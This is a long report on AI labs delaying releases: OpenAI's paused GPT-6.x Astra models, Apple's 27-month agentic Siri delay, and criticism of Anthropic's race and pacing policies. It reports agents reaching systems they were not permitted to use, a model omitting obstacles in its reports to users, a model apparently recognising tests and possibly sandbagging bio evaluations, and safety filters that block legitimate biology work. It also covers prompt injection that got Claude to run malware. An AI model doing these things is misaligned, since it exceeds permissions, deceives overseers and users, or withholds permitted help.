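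The omitted obstacles matter because poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may report better than GPT-6.1 Astra but worse than GPT-6 Astra, the older release used in the quoted comparison. Even so, OpenAI launched a model whose reporting was worse than an earlier release's, soon after withholding another model partly for poor reporting.

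GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Good test scores are less reassuring if a model behaves better in tests than in actual use. thezvi suspects that the model deliberately did badly on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, though this is his interpretation of mixed results. Outside evaluators disagreed with each other, and Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology where OpenAI had found little change.

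OpenAI restarted its frontier training 47 days before it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. If any of the model's reinforcement learning took place after the restart, that training and every test of the finished model had to fit into those 47 days. That is far longer than the few days in the Financial Times account, but far shorter than the six months OpenAI gave GPT-4, a much less capable model.

### What set off the delays

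OpenAI held back its most capable models even while rivals launched theirs. It paused training twice, both times after its agents had reached systems they had no permission to use. OpenAI knew before the July incident that agents could misbehave, but the incident raised its estimate of the harm. A higher estimate can affect whether it launches or waits, even if rivals do nothing differently.

Two of the delays followed test results. OpenAI slowed Astra because of a cybersecurity evaluation, under a rule it had written long before, and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. In these cases the safety process worked as intended and caught a problem before release. But both decisions came within three months of the Hugging Face incident, after which OpenAI had raised its standards, so it is hard to know whether it would have made the same decisions a year earlier.

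OpenAI delayed an earlier launch without an incident prompting it. In July 2025, Altman postponed the company's first open model in years, a week before its planned release, to allow more safety tests. He said nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out, according to Liberal.gr, a Greek news site relaying TechCrunch. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, 25 days after announcing the delay. Safety may not have been the whole reason, because on the day of the announcement Moonshot had released Kimi K2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding benchmarks.

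Incidents probably play a smaller role in delays and pauses than public records suggest. A company that spends an extra month on tests doesn't have to announce it, but one whose agents have broken into another company has to explain its response. Outsiders can't count unannounced delays or unannounced decisions to cut testing short.

The pauses seem to have lost OpenAI little business so far. Its share of the businesses on Ramp rose in September and then held steady. Longer restrictions could be more expensive. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet would be worth the burden for a company acting alone, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).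 Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy, so OpenAI was not entirely alone.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed tools to coordinate the pace of development. In November he proposed one, according to Elbadil (2026), an Arabic news site. All developers would use the same measure to report how well their models predict text, and use the results to decide when to slow down.

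## Apple's delay of the agentic Siri

Apple took 27 months to release the version of Siri it announced in June 2024, and for part of that time it advertised features that no customer could use. OpenAI's pauses in 2026, by comparison, lasted days or weeks. Apple earns most of its money from devices, so it had less reason to hurry than a company that sells access to models.

### Promise and postponement

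On 10 June 2024 Apple (2024) announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. Siri would draw on personal context, meaning the user's own messages, emails and files. It would have onscreen awareness, so a user who received a friend's new address in a text could ask Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. It would also take hundreds of actions within and across apps, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to someone. The main text mostly described these abilities in the future tense, but one picture caption used the present tense for the hundreds of actions.

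The iPhone 16 went on sale that September without them. Apple still built much of the phone's launch marketing around the more personal Siri, according to The Keyword. In one advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri gave it.

On 7 March 2025 Apple said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year". It also withdrew the Ramsey advertisement. Bloomberg reported later that month that chief executive Tim Cook had taken Siri away from John Giannandrea, the head of AI, and given it to Mike Rockwell, who had led work on the Vision Pro headset. In September, 9to5Mac's *Siri just got five surprise iOS 26 features, here’s what’s new* relayed reports that the upgrade would arrive the following spring, but it did not arrive then.

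In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported a price of roughly $1 billion a year, according to TechCabal's *From Siri AI to iOS27* (2026). Apple executives told reporters that the new models were not rebranded versions of Gemini, according to The Indian Express' *Apple lets everyone try Siri AI with iOS 27 public beta*. They said Apple had used its own data and distilled the models from Gemini, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

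Apple presented the result, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026 and released it on 14 September. By then Apple had a new chief executive, John Ternus, who had run hardware engineering (*Everything Apple Announced at WWDC 2026* (2026)).

### What customers had by December 2026

The September release was a beta in English. Users had to opt in, and some had to join a waiting list, according to Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI*. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October, according to an announcement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026).

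| Ability | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Find information in messages, emails and photos | Released |
| Answer questions about what is on the screen | Released |
| Act in Apple's own apps | Released for tasks such as drafting an email or editing and sharing photos, with more in testing |
| Act in other companies' apps | Limited to certain apps and tasks |
| Fill in forms and make bookings on websites | Not available at launch, and no release announced since |

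The wider set of actions in other companies' apps was available only as a developer preview. It would let users book a table or place an order through Siri, but Apple planned to accept the updated apps only from spring 2027 (ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026)). Apple was also testing more actions in its own apps, such as unsubscribing from mailing lists and managing browser tabs. Mynet's *Türkçe Siri AI'lı iOS 27.3 geliyor* predicted that update would arrive in December, whereas AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) predicted that greater control would not arrive until spring 2027.

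Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so PhoneArena overstated its reach when it wrote that it ships to "well over a billion iPhones". In the European Union it worked on Macs but not on iPhones, iPads or watches. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms that covers iPhone and iPad software but not Mac software. Siri AI was not available to customers in China.

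BGR's *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* shows that Apple had delivered part of what it promised in 2024. Siri found the reviewer's holiday dates in her email, then found a friend's message confirming that the airport transfer was free. At other times it didn't respond. She and PhoneArena's testers judged it worse than Gemini.

The standard for assistants had also changed while Apple was working. *Apple finally built a smarter Siri*, a September Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, compared Siri AI with Instinct and Muse. Instinct could register an account on an obscure website, read a children's football team's fixtures there and add every match to a parent's calendar. Siri AI could not do this, and it did not yet work smoothly with Gmail.

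### Private data, other companies' apps and real actions

One of Apple's examples from 2024 was the question "When is Mom's flight landing?" To answer it, Siri has to identify the user's mother, search messages and emails for her travel plans, choose the upcoming flight rather than last year's, extract the flight number and look up its current arrival time. If Siri got each of these five steps right 95% of the time, it would give the right answer only 77% of the time.

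The agentic Siri would also handle private information, so Apple processes requests on the device or on servers that do not keep the data. A model that runs on a phone has to fit in the phone's memory, and not keeping data limits what Apple's engineers can learn from failed requests. Former Apple AI staff told the Wall Street Journal that the company's stance on privacy can slow product development.

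Siri acts within apps through "app intents", developers' definitions of what their apps can do (Axios' *Meet "Apple Intelligence," the iPhone maker's flavor of AI* (2024)). These structured commands are more predictable than an agent that uses screenshots to decide where to click, but Siri cannot use an action that nobody has defined. If an app has its own types of data, its developers must define those for Siri too. According to Cassinelli, who writes about Apple's automation tools, an action normally has 30 seconds to finish, but developers can use a special type for longer jobs.

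In interviews in June 2025, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said the first architecture worked well enough to demonstrate but could not reach the quality customers expected, so Apple moved to a second one. Bloomberg later reported that he had told staff the first design was a hybrid, with one system for Siri's old commands and another, based on language models, for new requests.

Bloomberg reported in March 2025 that Robby Walker, a senior director on Siri, told his staff the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Bloomberg did not explain how Apple measured this, and the rate could differ widely between easy and hard requests.

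An assistant that handles one billion requests a day would fail 200 million times a day at 80% reliability, 50 million times at 95%, and one million times at 99.9%. In 2024 Apple said Siri received 1.5 billion requests a day, though many were for timers and other simple jobs that the old system handled well.

The kind of failure matters more to the case for waiting than the number of failures, because the same calculation also gives 950 million successes. Suppose one failure in a thousand sends a private message to the wrong person. Apple would cause 50,000 of these mistakes a day, while an equally reliable startup with one million daily requests would cause 50. Each user runs the same risk with either company. But finding and fixing the fault may cost both companies about the same, and Apple's fix would protect a thousand times as many people, so Apple has more reason to make it before release.

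### Restraint, inability or a premature announcement

Apple may have deliberately held back an agent that was not good enough. It postponed features it had already advertised, knowing this would be embarrassing. Rivals have released agents that seemed no more dependable, as Anthropic did when it let Claude control users' Macs. Apple's eventual release was also cautious, with an opt-in and a waiting list.

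Security may have been part of the reason. Willison suggested in March 2025 that prompt injection could explain the delay, because the new Siri would read untrusted emails, have access to private data and act for the user. Apple has not confirmed this. Its executives spoke mainly about quality, which need not involve security.

Further evidence suggests that Apple could not build what it had promised. It replaced the architecture and the manager in charge, then turned to a competitor's models. The Information reported in April 2025 that members of the Siri team had never seen working versions of some features in the 2024 demonstration. Greg Joswiak, Apple's head of marketing, said the company had filmed real, working software. Both accounts could be partly true, since a prototype can work in a prepared demonstration and still fail on an ordinary user's disorganised inbox.

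Neither explanation accounts for the advertising. Apple announced the features a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, when investors were asking how Apple would respond, and used them to sell a new phone before the features were ready. Competitive pressure is a plausible reason, but no public document shows that it determined the timing, and Apple holds the developer conference where it announced the features every June anyway.

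Apple's later conduct suggests it regarded the early announcement as a mistake. In June 2026, Apple opened Siri AI to developers the same day it presented the software, though they had to join a waiting list (MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026)). Outsiders could therefore soon compare the software with the demonstration, which they could not do in 2024.

The three readings apply to different decisions. Competition probably encouraged Apple to announce the features early, technical failure made it miss the date, and restraint kept it from releasing a version that failed at least one time in five. Apple deserves credit for holding that version back, but it had not planned a 27-month wait.

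### The cost of waiting

Any loss of iPhone sales from the delay is hard to detect. The research firm Counterpoint found that the iPhone 17 outsold the iPhone 16 by 14% in its first ten days in the United States and China, MacRumors reported. Apple's sales in China rose 37% in October 2025, to a record for that month. Apple Intelligence was not available there, so it cannot have caused the rise. Counterpoint's analyst credited people replacing phones they had bought during the pandemic. Apple might have sold even more with a better Siri.

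Apple's shares rose about 9% in 2025, compared with about 16% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were worried about both AI and tariffs on products that Apple makes in Asia, and the share price doesn't show how much effect each worry had.

The loss of staff was more visible. Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's models, left for Meta in July 2025, and Bloomberg reported that Meta had offered him more than $200 million. The Financial Times counted about a dozen AI researchers who left Apple that year, and Walker left in the autumn. Meta was recruiting from every leading laboratory at the time, so some might have left even if Siri had been on schedule.

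Buyers sued Apple over the advertising within two weeks of the postponement. In May 2026 Apple asked a court to approve a $250 million settlement, while denying wrongdoing, according to TechCabal. (The Keyword dates the settlement to December 2025, which may be when the two sides reached terms.) The settlement covers about 36 million phones sold between June 2024 and March 2025 and offers owners $25 to $95 each. Before legal fees, the fund could pay the $25 minimum on at most 10 million phones, so the two sides evidently expected most owners not to claim. The $250 million equals roughly ten hours of Apple's iPhone revenue, which was about $210 billion in 2025. Shareholders brought a separate suit in June 2025, claiming that Apple had misled them about its progress.

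### Why a device seller can wait

An iPhone owner who wants a better agent can install ChatGPT, Claude or Muse and keep the phone. Apple has already been paid for the device and may also take a share of the agent's subscription. In the launch calculation described earlier, Apple therefore loses only a small share of revenue to a rival each week it waits, but it would bear a large share of the harm from a bad launch, because an assistant that leaks private messages could put people off the phone. Anthropic, by contrast, sells no phones and loses a programmer's payments as soon as they move from Claude Code to Codex.

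Waiting also let Apple license Google's Gemini after it had failed to build the model it needed. The deal costs a billion dollars a year, about half a per cent of Apple's iPhone revenue, but it makes Apple depend on the company behind Android, the iPhone's main competitor.

This protection has limits. The Wall Street Journal article warns that if independent agents become much better than Siri, people may see less reason to pay extra for an iPhone and could switch to a cheaper Android phone. Apple has also begun to earn money from Siri use. Multiplayer.it's *Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3* reports that Siri AI is free up to a daily limit, and that the iOS 27.3 beta offers a higher limit with a paid iCloud+ storage plan of at least 200 gigabytes. As this revenue grows, a late or weak assistant will cost Apple more.

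Amazon had a similar delay with its assistant Alexa. It demonstrated a version based on a language model in September 2023, announced it again as Alexa+ in February 2025, and opened it to everyone in the United States in February 2026. Rohit Prasad, who led the work, told the Financial Times in January 2025 that the obstacles included invented answers, speed and the large number of services connected to Alexa. Since two companies with old, widely used assistants had much the same problem, it is less likely that Apple's delay came from unusual caution. But Amazon let a growing group of customers use Alexa+ for nearly a year before the full release, so it could learn from their complaints, while Apple kept its new Siri from outside testers until June 2026.

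## Safety-focused labs and the charge of speeding up the race

Anthropic depends on selling its models, unlike Apple, which could postpone its agent because it had iPhones to sell. Yet Anthropic's founders started the company because they worried about what such models might do. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that they left OpenAI partly because they felt its leaders did not take their concerns seriously. Critics accuse Anthropic of speeding up the race it warns about. Anthropic replies that a careful company has to be near the front to influence the others.

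### Three companies with the same worry

OpenAI began with similar fears. In its 2018 charter, it warned of a race that would leave no time for precautions. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most paid work) before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets this test, and it decides for itself which projects count as safety-conscious.

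Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, tried to avoid the product race by founding Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They said the company would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not rush the work. Rivals therefore have no product launches from the company to match. But investors had put about $3 billion into it by the spring of 2025, so a company can still draw money into the race without a product.

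Outsiders can also learn less about a lab that sells nothing. Stix and colleagues point out that outside researchers know least about the systems that companies use only internally. Sutskever said in November 2025 that he might change the plan, partly because he saw value in people encountering powerful AI in the world. Anthropic makes a similar argument for releasing its models.

### Anthropic's reasons for competing

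Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the founding argument. Anthropic expected the most serious problems to appear only in models with nearly human abilities, and it expected some safety methods to work only on large models. Buying access to another company's model would not be enough, because researchers need to examine and retrain the model itself. A laboratory that wants to study these dangers therefore has to build frontier models, which are about as capable as the best available.

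Anthropic acknowledged that this plan had a downside. It wanted to avoid safety research that speeds up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it also feared that too much caution would leave careful researchers working on outdated systems.

Frontier models are expensive, so safety-focused labs that build them need revenue or investors. It is less clear how much of that money reaches safety research. Anthropic disclosed that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. A single week may not be typical, and some safety work needs more staff time than computing. Still, most of the research computing that customers help pay for goes to work other than safety.

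When Anthropic released computer use in October 2024, it gave another reason for moving early. It judged that its models did not yet pose catastrophic risks, so it preferred to find the problems with computer use then rather than add the ability later to a more dangerous model. Within two days of the release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could trick Claude into downloading and running malicious software.

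Finding a problem early helps only if the company fixes it before giving the agent more access. Anthropic improved its defences against prompt injection, so the early start was useful, but the company gave its agents access to users' own browsers and email without waiting for a complete fix.

Amodei calls his broader strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is workable and rivals then feel pressure to adopt it. For example, he says that when recruits join because of a particular practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

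### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic runs two races at once, and that it draws rivals into both by competing to build superintelligence so that it can set an example. He might accept this if the example were good enough, but he considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He also suspects that recruits sometimes praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

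In *Anthropic*, his notes on the founding essay, Andy Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss incentives. Founders, investors and staff all stand to gain from going faster, so he thinks a promise to resist that pressure needs a detailed defence. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety research.

Some critics reject the whole approach. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier development. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she told Shapira that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic. Two Anthropic employees left in late summer 2026 with related complaints. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that one of them, Jacob Coxon, said companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence",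 and that the other, safety researcher Joe Benton, said the companies were underinvesting in safety.

Another charge is that a company that needs money will weaken its commitments. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that senior safety staff sent a warning to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They feared that without the right safeguards, people could use the model to help create bioweapons. Anthropic concluded that its ordinary safeguards were enough and released the model on 24 February, along with the first preview of Claude Code. In May it launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer rule out the danger. Anthropic had little time to decide about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its safety staff were able to take their concern straight to the chief executive.

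Financial pressure has grown since then. Anthropic has more than $500 billion in spending commitments for the coming years, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. That is about six years of revenue at October's run rate, so a long pause could leave the company unable to pay for computing it has already ordered.

Anthropic's ownership structure gives its safety policies some protection from investors. Public shareholders have no say in how its seven founders run the company, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Investors therefore cannot vote to abandon a safety policy, or to enforce one if the founders drop it, although they can sell their shares or refuse to provide more money.

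### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some critics say Anthropic broke a promise never to release the most capable model. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. The post says Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

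Anthropic's published text is weaker than the promise the company allegedly made. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first kept it for safety research. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic described a cautious decision about one model but did not promise to treat later ones the same way.

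In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that an Anthropic fundraising document described plans for a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. Anthropic also suggested in the document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

The evidence for a promise comes mainly from conversations. The writer Gwern Branwen has said that he came away from a discussion with Amodei in October 2022 believing that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research but release only models that did not raise the standard of publicly available models. This version is compatible with the fundraising document, which concerned what Anthropic would build, but not with the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, when Anthropic said the model beat its peers on most common benchmarks.

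Several people reporting a similar impression is better evidence than one person's memory, but it does not establish that Anthropic made a commitment, and no public document contains the promise. The evidence supports the narrower criticism that Anthropic publicly expressed reluctance to speed up progress, which some of the people it dealt with apparently took as a firm policy, and did not explain clearly when its approach changed.

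### Who launched first

If Anthropic had driven the race in agents, its products should usually have come first. They did so in some categories:

| Type of agent | First prominent launch | Anthropic's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Background coding | Cognition, March 2024 | October 2025 |
| Computer use | Anthropic, October 2024 | The same |
| Deep research | Google, December 2024 | April 2025 |
| Coding in the terminal, from a large laboratory | Anthropic, February 2025 | The same |
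| The user's own browser | Perplexity, July 2025 (Google had private testers earlier) | August 2025 |
| Always-on personal agent | OpenClaw, November 2025 | October 2026 |

Anthropic was clearly first with computer use, which became a standard feature, and with Claude Code, which set the pattern for coding agents. It was also early with Cowork, though Microsoft already sold agents inside its office programs.

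Anthropic released its agent first, but that does not show that it caused its rivals to build theirs. The Information reported in February 2024, eight months before Anthropic's beta, that OpenAI was developing software to operate a customer's computer. It reported Google's plans for a similar agent within days of the beta, too soon for Google to have started in response. Anthropic may have hurried both companies to finish, but The Information reported in January 2025 that worries about prompt injection had helped to delay OpenAI's agent. Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for safety, had already accepted that risk by releasing its beta.

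The evidence that competitors reacted is stronger for Claude Code. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, within two months, long enough to build a harness, and SpaceX bought Cursor partly to compete with Claude Code and similar agents. Anthropic's commercial success therefore seems to have drawn imitation and money into coding agents, as the critics claim.

Even an unreleased product can speed up a rival. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours in 2022 of an Anthropic chatbot, which added to the pressure to release ChatGPT. If that is right, Anthropic helped start the chatbot race while holding Claude back. But it is hard to blame Anthropic much for a rumour, and OpenAI also had its own reasons to launch.

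### Which practices spread

In the race-to-the-top argument, rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices. The best example of such copying is the frontier safety policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind published a similar policy in May 2024, and at a summit in Seoul the same month, sixteen companies promised to write one.

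Anthropic was first, but the others were not simply copying it. The organisation now called METR had helped develop the idea, and the British government was asking companies for such policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic's example probably made it harder for rivals to call the idea impractical.

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic with employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly made the same promise almost immediately. Mowshowitz reports that both labs have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access the promise implied, partly to protect trade secrets.

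Competitors are less likely to copy safety practices that drive customers away. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate work, often enough that biologists joke about them. According to Amodei, competitors have sometimes exploited this by advertising their own models as more permissive.

Weaker commitments can also spread among developers. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its policy saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted its own clause about rivals six months later. There is no proof that OpenAI took the idea from Anthropic, but a leading company's example can make exceptions as well as safeguards look acceptable.

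Rivals copied helpful technology at least as readily. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a free standard for connecting models to tools and data. OpenAI adopted it four months later. The standard made any company's agents easier to extend because programmers no longer had to build each connection separately.

### What would have happened without Anthropic

In the same talk, Amodei called the years since he left OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab. It is a poor experiment, because the two companies watch, copy and recruit from each other. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have moved more slowly because it had less competition, or been less careful because nobody was setting an example.

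The race might also have been faster without Anthropic. Its founders included the team that led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model of 2020. Had they stayed, they could have helped OpenAI build its next models sooner. The effect of Anthropic's fundraising is similarly hard to assess. thezvi puts the total at $141 billion. Investors would probably have given some of that money to Anthropic's rivals instead.

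A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to establish. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in *T* months without the laboratory, and that safety researchers around the world make steady progress until then. The laboratory brings the date forward by *a* months but raises the rate of safety progress by a fraction *g*. More safety work gets done before the danger arrives only if

(*T* − *a*)(1 + *g*) > *T*, which means *g* > *a*/(*T* − *a*)

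If the danger is five years away and a safety-focused laboratory brings it six months closer, the laboratory has to raise the world's rate of safety progress by more than 11% to justify this. The threshold rises to 25% if the laboratory brings the danger a year closer, and to 33% if the danger is only two years away and the laboratory brings it six months closer. The same acceleration therefore needs a larger benefit to justify it when the danger is closer.

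The calculation treats all safety research as equally useful. Anthropic would argue that research on frontier models is far more useful than research on older ones, which raises *g*. Critics would reply that *a* should include the extra speed of every rival that reacts to Anthropic. Nobody appears to have measured either number. The launch record suggests that Anthropic brought some products forward, but a terminal program released two months early may do little to hasten dangerous AI. Anthropic's effect through investment could be much larger, and is also the hardest part to estimate.

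### Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic's original policy was its clearest answer to the charge that competition would weaken it. The company promised to pause training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind them, regardless of what its rivals were doing, except perhaps in an extreme emergency.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general promise. Anthropic now says it would delay development if it believed that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Without a significant lead, it would not necessarily stop. Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals, which give outsiders more to examine but don't require a pause.

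Anthropic reasoned that a careful company that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and can no longer do frontier research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would adopt similar rules, but most had not.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the change among nine ways he thought Anthropic's conduct contradicted its warnings. Mowshowitz reproduces the list and Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also criticised Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main policy and places no binding limits on its internal use of models. Amodei defended both documents, saying they give the company the flexibility it needs.

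The new condition would rarely apply in a close race. If two labs are a few weeks apart, each can reasonably say that it has no significant lead, and neither has to stop. The old promise would have worked even then, though keeping it would have done the company serious harm. A promise that a company would drop under pressure provides little assurance, so Anthropic was at least honest to change the text before it faced the decision. But investors, employees and regulators had treated the earlier version as evidence that Anthropic would accept that harm.

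Amodei says Anthropic still makes choices that hurt its competitive position. It first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, after it had built stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. Meanwhile, it gave selected partners access so they could fix their software. He estimates that the delay used up much of a lead of several months. Mowshowitz, who is often critical, agrees that several such decisions put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though he thinks circumstances forced some of them.

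### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His reasons were that models were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had just shown in the Hugging Face attack what a misaligned group of agents could do. He thought even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

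Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then an agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and finally an agreement that included authoritarian governments. He did not ask for a halt, and Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and China objected to what it saw as an attempt to hold it back.

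Anthropic kept releasing products after the essay. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days later, and Claude Duet followed on 21 October. International Business Times' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Duet To Challenge OpenAI And Meta* (2026) described Duet as putting the company in more direct competition with the makers of Dots and Muse. Anthropic also made auto mode the default in most of its apps that autumn.

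Opus 5.5 is weaker evidence of inconsistency than Duet, because Anthropic must have done nearly all the work on it before the essay. A company can build an always-on agent around an existing model, so launching one does not break a promise to slow the improvement of models. But it does give agents more freedom to act without a person, and Amodei's main example of danger was a group of agents that had gone beyond their instructions. His plan would directly control how fast models gain skill, but it would limit autonomy only if the agreed safety standards happened to cover it. Anthropic did restrict who could use Duet at first and what it could do without approval.

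Amodei told Calvin that several items on his list, such as designing chips and buying computing power, were ordinary business that predated the essay. This is a better defense against the charge of hypocrisy than against the charge of acceleration, since computing power ordered in the spring can still train a model the following year. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better, including a comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place" and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

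### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had independently moved the start of pretraining for its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks, which no incident had prompted, would give staff time to improve security and alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

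Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company also began testing a rule that a newly trained frontier model may not, for its first 14 days, help make the next generation more capable, though safety and security researchers can use it during that time.

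Some readers had dismissed the September essay as marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale. That explanation fits the November announcement less well, because the company had already raised its money and its shares had been trading since 19 November. The timing raises a different concern, because people who bought shares on the first day learned of the delay 11 days later. Anthropic also did slightly more on its own than thezvi had expected from its prospectus, which he read as ruling out any unilateral pacing beyond the evaluators.

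The 14-day rule slows development only slightly. If each generation took 120 days to develop and the wait stopped all progress on the next one, the rule would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. The real effect is smaller because research can continue with the previous model during the wait. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 50% to 75% under the same assumptions.

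### Can one company slow the race?

Anthropic's main defence is that slowing down alone would change little. If it delays a dangerous ability that it would otherwise reach before its nearest rival, the date on which anyone reaches that ability moves back by the length of the delay or of Anthropic's lead, whichever is shorter. With a three-month lead, a six-week delay moves the date by six weeks, but a one-year delay moves it by only three months. If Anthropic is already behind, its delay does not move the date at all. The condition in version 3.0 follows this reasoning, and Google, for one, was still launching new Gemini 4 models in November.

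The calculation assumes that rivals do not react. They might speed up to take Anthropic's customers, so that the delay achieves less than calculated, or they might slow down because a competitor is no longer close behind. They might also copy the delay. Amodei's case for competing depends on rivals following Anthropic's example, so he cannot consistently assume that they would ignore its restraint. Critics are also inconsistent if they claim that every Anthropic launch makes rivals hurry but that its safety practices influence nobody.

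The record partly reconciles the two sides. Rivals have followed Anthropic quickly when copying was cheap or profitable, as with coding agents, connection standards and a public promise to admit evaluators. They have been slower to copy biological filters that lose them customers, and a long delay costs far more than a filter. Rivals will therefore probably copy one company's products more readily than its expensive restraint.

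This is a reason for the laws Amodei now favours, which would bind every frontier developer in the United States at once. In the November essay he also wrote, in contrast to the leaked draft, that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, objects that rules written around the largest laboratories would protect them from newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). American law would also not bind Chinese developers, but Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it.
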